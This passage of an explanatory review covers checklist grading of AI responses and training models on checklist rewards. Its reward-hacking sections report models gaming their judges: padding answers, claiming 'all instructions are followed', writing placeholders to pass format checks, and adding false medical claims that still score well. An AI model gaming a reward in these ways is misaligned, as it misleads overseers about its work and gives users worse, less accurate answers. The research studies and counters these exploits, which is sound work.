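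The researchers also tested selective use, in which a judge gets the checklist only when its judgment seems uncertain. Each judge first graded every response or pair ten times without a checklist. For pairs, they measured uncertainty by counting the votes for the less popular response, so a 7–3 split scored 3. The judge used the checklist only if this number reached a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 5. For ratings, they used the spread of the ten scores in the same way.

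Testing six kinds of checklist with eight judges gave 48 settings for each task. Selective checklist use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 settings on the pairs and in none on the ratings.

All 20 significant improvements came from four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved with all six kinds of checklist, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with five, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three. The other four judges, including a larger Gemma 2, didn't improve significantly with any. Chance alone would produce only two or three significant results out of 48. But the six results for each judge aren't independent, because they depend on the same pairs and the same verdicts made without a checklist, so it is safer to say that selective use helped about half of the judges.

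The paper also doesn't say whether selective use improved on using no checklist or on using one every time. An improvement over no checklist would show that checklists help in doubtful cases, while an improvement over using one every time would show that they do harm in clear ones. Other results suggest that checklists generally helped somewhat on the pairs, because six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. None of the six kinds of checklist was best overall. For example, GPT-4o did best with Specify on both tasks, while the smaller Qwen2.5 did best with Self-refine.

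One reason for the lack of improvement on ratings may be that the human raters agreed less with one another, which limits how closely a judge can match them. The InFoBench set is also much smaller, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect.

### Sound items that lower agreement with people

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked for the items that helped or hurt, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the judge. They first measured whether a whole list moved the judge closer to the human score:

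gain = |human score − score without the list| − |human score − score with the list|

If people gave a response 5, and the judge gave it 4 without the checklist and 4.6 with it, the gap between the judge's score and the human score fell from 1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.6. For checklists with a large positive or negative gain, the researchers removed one item at a time and graded the response again. They counted an item as harmful if removing it brought the judge's score closer to the human score.

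In the lists that hurt, about 40% of the items were harmful by this test (3,847 of 9,157 on LLMBar and 599 of 1,472 on InFoBench). Most of them changed the score only slightly. The group then compared the generated items that mattered most on InFoBench with the items that Qin and colleagues' experts had written. Of the 102 most harmful items, 75 had the same meaning as a human-written one, compared with only 29 of the 56 helpful items. The group also read the most harmful items from both collections and judged more than 85% of them to be reasonable questions.

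They suggest that the human ratings are at fault, since raters may not apply criteria that they or other people would endorse. This could well be true of some items. If a user asks for a letter of about 250 words and the raters don't count the words, a checklist item on length will move the judge's score away from theirs even when the judge is correct.

There are at least two other explanations. A small judge may answer a good item incorrectly, and counting words is a known weakness. The test is also unstable. For a request to rewrite an email asking for a day off in a more professional tone, four of the six lists included the item "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?", word for word. The test classed it as helpful in two of those lists, harmful in a third and neither in the fourth. Whether an item counts as harmful must therefore depend partly on the other items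 in the list or on random variation in the judge's scores.

Some checklists include items that go beyond the user's request. For a request to name the language of a short piece of code, one checklist had two items, on whether the response recognized the `printf` function and the syntax as typical of C. People and the judge without the checklist both gave the response a 5, but with the checklist the judge's score moved away from the human score. A response that answered only "C" would do what the user asked but fail both items.

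### Lawyers' choices and lawyers' checklists

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, seems to contradict InFoBench. In the study, 51 practicing lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience evaluated documents for 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle, such as revising a clause in a client's favor or preparing questions for jurors. For some tasks, a lawyer scored three documents against a checklist written by legal experts, which gave points for good features and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. For other tasks, the lawyer saw the documents in pairs and chose the better one in each. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

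The group needed a standard that didn't come from either grading method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at one of three quality levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The prompt set the level for six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. A grading method did well if it ranked the documents in the intended order.

| Measure | Choosing between two documents | Checklist |
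|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes the gap look wider than it is for any one lawyer. The group combined the judgments of about 17 lawyers for each task and method, which turns a modest individual tendency into a fairly reliable ranking. With only three levels to rank, one swap between neighbors also lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. The second row shows how often a single comparison was right, where guessing would be right half the time. The difference of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

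Lawyers filling in a checklist also grade each document separately, while those making an overall judgment see two documents and choose between them. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on its own. Having some lawyers rate single documents from 1 to 5, or compare two documents item by item, would show how much of the gap between the methods comes from the checklist.

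The lists may also have covered few of the qualities that varied between documents. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, and the higher-level document usually won the rest. Legal experts had written the lists before the study, and it is easier to write an item on whether a memo mentions a deadline than on whether it handles ambiguity well. Different items might have done better, but the result can also be read as evidence for the overall judgment, since the lawyers could reward depth and nuance without anyone defining them.

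GPT-5.4 and other judges also recovered the order better by comparing documents than by using checklists. But GPT-5.4's rankings didn't match the lawyers' closely under either method, with an average correlation of 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for checklists.

### How much of the preference was for length

Higher-level documents were nearly always longer, so a grader who always picked the longer document would have recovered the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. The excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one.

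To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer saw the excellent document from a pair they had already judged, next to a new version of the weaker one. Claude wrote the new version at the same lower level but made it longer than the excellent document. The table shows how often the lawyers preferred the excellent document.

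| Comparison | Excellent document longer | Weaker document longer |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the reversal, the lawyers chose the weaker document more often than the excellent one. Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model:

preference before = 50% + quality + length

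preference after = 50% + quality − length

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives 13.3 points for length, which leaves 7.0 points for quality. So about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing is associated with length. The estimate for quality is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. The model assumes that rewriting the weaker document changed only its length, but a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, which a lawyer could reasonably value. In the original comparisons, the lawyers also didn't favor the longer document more when the length gap was larger. They recovered the intended order 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

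The lawyers didn't repeat the checklist scoring on the new documents, so the study can't show whether the change would have affected checklist scores. It might have, because a longer document has more chances to mention whatever an item requires. The comparison shows that a clear win for overall judgments can depend heavily on a feature nobody intended to test.

### Checklists in clinical examinations

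Medical educators have compared checklist scores with overall judgments for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, students perform a series of set tasks, such as examining a patient, while an examiner watches. The examiner can tick off actions that a panel of experts considers essential, or give a global rating of how well the student performed overall.

The arguments are much the same as those about language models. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* describes checklists as more objective and reliable, but notes that they often fail to show whether a student performed badly because of a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning. Global ratings cover the whole performance but are more open to bias.

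Examiners of doctors can test a scoring method on candidates with different amounts of training, an advantage that people who evaluate language models lack. A good method should give higher scores to more experienced doctors. According to *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound skills, earlier research suggested that experts' global ratings are better than checklists at measuring increasing competence. One possible reason is that an experienced doctor may need only three questions to reach a diagnosis, while a careful student asks all ten on the checklist and scores higher.

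The ultrasound study found a smaller difference between the two methods. Both distinguished levels of expertise among its 45 physicians, and the checklist scores were more reliable. But its checklist rated each item on a five-point scale, which the researchers suggest is why it did better than the yes/no lists in earlier studies. The result therefore gives little support to yes/no checklists. The researchers also note that the global rating is quicker, so an examination using it could include more cases and examiners, which would make the results more reliable.

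*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) also reports that many studies have found that global ratings, or ratings of a few broad areas, may indicate competence better than checklists do. Yet the checklist is the gold standard for these examinations. If researchers judge a new rating by how closely it matches the checklist, they can't find it to be better than the checklist.

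The order of grading is also a problem in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015). Twelve raters watched students perform tasks such as stitching skin, completed a checklist and then gave global ratings. Completing the checklist first could have influenced the global ratings, while InFoBench used the reverse order, so its overall ratings could have influenced the judgments on individual items.

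These studies are only a rough guide to grading text. Their global ratings usually come from clinicians who know the task well, while a judge or a paid annotator may know less about the subject than the person who wrote the checklist. A checklist helps more when the grader wouldn't otherwise know what to look for.

### Scores and successful work

An objective result allows a more direct test of whether a response achieved its purpose. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents raw data from tissue samples and asked for a scientific conclusion, such as which cell programs are more active in the part of a tumor most closely related to its metastases. A program checked the final answer against one that scientists had reproduced from the data. Four judges also scored 792 attempts on written criteria for intermediate steps,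 such as choosing the right comparison or noticing mislabeled samples.

The judges' scores correlated strongly with one another, at 0.93 on average, but their average score correlated only weakly, at 0.24, with whether the final answer was correct.

The scores were more useful than their correlation of 0.24 with success suggests. Only 5.9% of the attempts succeeded, and even a good score usually has a low correlation with such a rare result. Successful attempts scored 72.2% on average and failed ones 45.8%. A randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one about 79% of the time. But small differences in score meant little, and some models scored higher than their results justified. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 tied for the most correct answers, but Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 46.5% on the criteria and GPT-5.5 averaged about 63%.

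These criteria grade an agent's process, whereas a requirement checklist grades the response itself. The study also has no overall judgments, so it doesn't show whether a judge who read each attempt and gave it one score would have predicted success better or worse than the criteria did.

### Why neither method can be the standard for the other

A grader making an overall judgment can notice problems that nobody thought to write down, such as ten reviews that all sound the same or a legal argument that covers every point but is unpersuasive. But the grader can also be influenced by length, neat formatting or a confident tone without realizing it. A checklist makes the grader consider each listed requirement, but doesn't cover anything left off the list.

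Checklist items don't fully protect against first impressions either. Yang and colleagues point to research on the halo effect, in which a grader's general opinion of a piece of work influences their marks on separate criteria. Someone who likes a response may be generous about whether its summary "captures the key points". The effect should be smaller for an item on the number of reviews, which leaves less room for opinion.

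Suppose the hotel manager receives two responses. Response A has ten dull reviews and meets all eight checklist items. Response B has ten varied, realistic reviews, but one of them is two sentences long, so it meets only seven. A scores higher on the checklist, but most people reading both would probably prefer B. Whether the error lies in the checklist score or in people's judgment depends on which we take as the standard.

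The purpose of the reviews can determine which response is better. For training receptionists, B is better, and the extra sentence does no harm. If the reviews are for a website that displays only one sentence each, the extra sentence is a fault that a reader could easily miss, and A may be the better choice. Neither score includes the purpose, and measuring the correlation between the two methods wouldn't make up for that. Both methods could be wrong about the same responses even if the correlation is high, and a low correlation wouldn't show which method to trust.

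Yang and colleagues make the same point about legal work, where each method defines quality in its own way. They describe three ways around the problem, none fully satisfactory. Researchers can measure agreement, but graders may agree because they all respond to something superficial. They can use an outside result, such as whether a brief wins, but a good brief may lose because the facts are against the client. Or they can deliberately create differences in quality, as Yang and colleagues did, but another feature, such as length, may vary along with quality.

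The manager could train one group of receptionists with each set of hotel reviews and compare how the groups handle real complaints. This would directly test whether the reviews serve their purpose, but it would cost far more than either kind of grading, and the result would apply only to those two sets.

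## Training models on checklist scores

Training on checklist scores, unlike testing with them, changes what a model writes, because the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A fault in the checklist that affects one response in a hundred can then spread to most of them. The ten dull hotel reviews would probably be rare in a test, but training would make them more common because they score perfectly. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when scores rise because of such faults, or because of a judge's mistakes, while the responses get no better.

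### One training step

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a number called a reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical version for medical and science questions. Before training, a stronger model writes 7 to 20 weighted items for each question, with a reference answer to work from. Each training step then has four parts:

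1. The model in training writes 16 different responses to the same question.
2. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, grades each response against the list.
3. A formula turns the grades into one reward per response, between 0 and 1.
4. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model.

For the comparison, GRPO calculates an advantage for each response:

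advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four sets of hotel reviews. The dull set meets all eight checklist items, a varied set with one overlong review meets seven, and the other two meet seven and six. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.088. The dull set therefore has an advantage of 1.41 and the varied set 0, so the update pushes the model toward dull reviews.

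An item that every response passes, or every response fails, changes all the rewards equally, so it cancels out and the model learns nothing from it. When the reward requires passing every item, a group in which every response fails at least one item has no effect on training. Guo and colleagues use such a reward, so they keep only training requests that a model passes some of the time.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method called direct preference optimization. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each request, and a judge grades both. Training then makes the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the other. The model never receives grades for new responses during training, so it should have less opportunity to learn to exploit faults in the checklist.

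### Checklist rewards and overall rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues offer the broadest comparison with other rewards. They built checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. To build each one, four small models answered the request, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways a response could fail and weighted each item. The same model judged new pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring every item from 0 to 100 and averaging 25 attempts. If a program could check an item, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They trained on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

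They also trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked without a checklist. In one version, the same judge gave each response a single score. In two others, the scores came from Skywork and ArmoRM, reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
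| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The IFEval and FollowBench columns give the share of responses that meet every condition, using the strict check for IFEval. The last two columns give win rates against a version of GPT-4 on general requests, adjusted for style or length.

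The comparison with the same judge is the most informative, because the main difference is the checklist. The checklist version did better on all five benchmarks, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. It also used the programs, but a version without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

The comparison with reward models is more mixed than one would expect from the paper's title. The checklist led on the three tests with specific constraints, though by only 0.6 points over ArmoRM on InFoBench. Skywork led on both tests of general requests. InFoBench and FollowBench also use checklists, so part of the gain there may reflect practice with the format. The checklist outperformed the same judge without one by 5.0 and 8.0 points on those two benchmarks, and by 3.7 to 4.0 on the other three. The larger gains on the first two are consistent with an effect of the shared format, but the gains on the other three show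 that the checklist also helps on tests that don't use checklists.

A reward that agrees more often with people doesn't necessarily train a better model. On the harder chat pairs in RewardBench, the Skywork reward model chose the better response 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist scores, yet training with Skywork made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench. The checklist scores were especially weak on safety, at 71.4% against Skywork's 93.0%, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't replace safety training.

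The quality of the checklists mattered too. When the large model wrote them from the request alone, without seeing responses that failed, the trained model scored 69.5 on IFEval, lower than before training. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours for training.

### How much of the gain comes from the list

Gunjal and colleagues compared training on checklist scores with training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating of each response. Qwen2.5-7B trained with their best checklist method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than it did when trained on the ratings. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

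In the best method, however, the judge read the checklist and gave the whole response one rating from 1 to 10, rather than grading each item separately. The result supports giving a judge a checklist more than adding up yes/no answers, which did less well.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of using a list from the effect of the information in it. The group trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

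| What the judge had besides the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's list | 32.0% |
| A model's list based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' list | 34.8% |

A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer raised the score by 12.0 points, while the reference answer alone raised it by 7.8. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether or not as a list. The physicians' checklists did no better than the best model-written ones. This result is much more favorable to models than RubricBench's, perhaps because these models could take the content from a reference answer.

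HealthBench, like the training, uses checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The trained model could therefore benefit from any habit that this judge rewards. GPQA-Diamond uses neither checklists nor that judge, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model's answers improved.

In the AdvancedIF project, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model. Experts wrote the benchmark's checklists, but a model trained on expert examples wrote the checklists used for training. They also trained the judge on human verdicts and explanations, and its agreement with experts, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with o3-mini.

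After training on checklist rewards, Llama 4 Maverick rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%. AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge use written criteria, while IFEval uses programs, so the format that the first two share with the training checklists could again explain part of the difference. The model also had little room to improve on IFEval. He et al. didn't train a model on overall ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether a checklist reward works better than a simpler one.

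Rewarding a model only when it met every checklist item led to a score of 58.1% on AdvancedIF, while rewarding it for the share of items met led to 53.6%. This gap is large, but AdvancedIF also gives credit only when every item is met, so it favors a model trained under the same rule.

### Exploiting the judge

Some exploits are easy to spot. The model in He and colleagues' study added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which raised the judge's grades. Viswanathan and colleagues' model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Models can also exploit checks run by programs. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and a model can pass the check for brackets by writing only the word "title" between them.

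Others are much harder to notice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three more capable models graded the same responses against the same lists. The group then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three models reject / weight of all newly credited items

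An item is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but didn't at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The rising rate doesn't prove that the model was getting better at exploiting the judge, because once a model has met most of the items it can, a larger share of new credits will come from the judge's random mistakes. The HealthBench results are firmer evidence of exploitation. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the stronger judge it was still improving at the end.

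Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. In 36.0% of cases, the item had several parts and the response met only some of them. For the hotel request, an example would be a summary that gives the overall sentiment but leaves out the key points. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or didn't fully support. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting compound items should prevent many mistakes of the first kind, but it wouldn't help with the other two kinds.

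The proportions were similar for both judges and barely changed during training, but the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. A developer could therefore grade a sample of responses before training and learn which mistakes to expect, but not how common they will become.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and tested it on a different set of questions. The score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the responses peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. A judge that was always too strict could lower every score, but that alone couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose.

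### High scores for worse responses

A stronger judge can't make up for a checklist that omits something important. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from before and after training. Their three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without checklists also rated five qualities from 1 to 7. Training changed the average ratings as follows:

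| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The checklists encouraged models to add content, because items that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items on accuracy or on things to avoid carried only 8.6%. During training, responses met more of the inclusion items (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the accuracy and avoidance items (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Responses also became longer and contained more false claims.

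No human compared the responses, so the judges without checklists may have marked down long answers just for their length. But a longer answer isn't better for a patient if it adds false statements. HealthBench doesn't show whether this happened, because it also gives about three quarters of its weight to inclusion items. A model can therefore improve on HealthBench while its answers become worse in ways the items don't cover, which is another reason to be cautious about gains on it.

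Instruction-following checklists may leave less room for this. The hotel request sets the number of reviews and the length of the summary, so extra material would fail an item, whereas an open question about a patient's symptoms has no such limits.

Training on a checklist can also reward dishonesty. Under the generated RubricBench list, a response failed for asking about a missing interest rate. Nobody trained a model on that list, but a reward based on it would favor guessing the rate over asking for it.

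### Countermeasures

The easiest remedy is to add items against known exploits. He and colleagues added two items to every list, which require a response to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations and to end with a complete sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give no measurements. Viswanathan and colleagues added one item with the maximum weight, which requires a response to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. Because this item combines several conditions, a judge could give too much credit to a response that meets only some of them.

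Such items work only for exploits that someone has already noticed. Adding generated items on likely errors may not help much either. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without them. They suggest that a model has trouble predicting which errors will matter.

Guo and colleagues combine the checklist with an overall check. A judge decides whether the response fulfills the purpose of the request, and the response earns a reward only if it passes this check and every checklist item. To measure exploitation, they use trap requests that invite a shortcut, such as copying a placeholder. The model took the shortcut on 14.53% of traps when trained without the overall check and on 7.60% when trained with it. The traps never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid detection. However, the traps cover only four known kinds of shortcut.

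This method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval and from 52.0% to 56.1% on FollowBench. These gains aren't directly comparable with those of Viswanathan and colleagues, because they report a FollowBench score of 71.4% for the same model before training.

Yang and colleagues try to make the checklist a less predictable target. Their method, Rubric Dropout, randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of the items at each training step. It scores all responses to a request on the same remaining items, so their rewards stay comparable. If two items are nearly equivalent and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. A variant therefore drops similar items together.

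Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In the science test, Claude's average score over the last 200 steps was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with half the items left out. On medical questions, the gain was 2.0 points. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, leaving out half the medical items made no difference. Dropout also can't add a missing requirement, since every item comes from the original list.

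Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science model had reached 67.5% by about step 200, ten points above the late average with dropout. Developers can't tell from the training judge's score that this point has passed. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for every grade would have cost about 20 times as much as using GPT-4o-mini, but developers can use a stronger judge for occasional checks.

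Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a second judge. The model writes responses with the checklist in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how probable those responses are for the same model with and without the checklist. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges' score peaked. But the signal depends on the same checklist, so it can't show that the checklist is wrong.

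Other work changes what the judge sees or tests its weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes items that a program can check and shows the judge only the material it needs for each item. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge known biases to study how a model learns to exploit them.

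*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of applying one reward to a whole response. In a sample of 1,000 math solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong but would have earned a reward. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have incurred a penalty.

Their judge links each item to a step in the solution, and the reward for that item affects only that step. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was higher than with the method of Gunjal and colleagues, by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Some solutions had earned credit for visible effort by repeatedly rewriting and rechecking earlier steps without improving the answer. On one of the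 benchmarks, the share of solutions that did this fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

The same idea could work for the hotel request, where a penalty for one overlong review needn't affect the other nine. But Xie and colleagues tested it on math and code, where a known answer or a program can show whether a solution is correct. Hotel reviews can't be checked this way, so the reward would depend entirely on the checklist and the judge.
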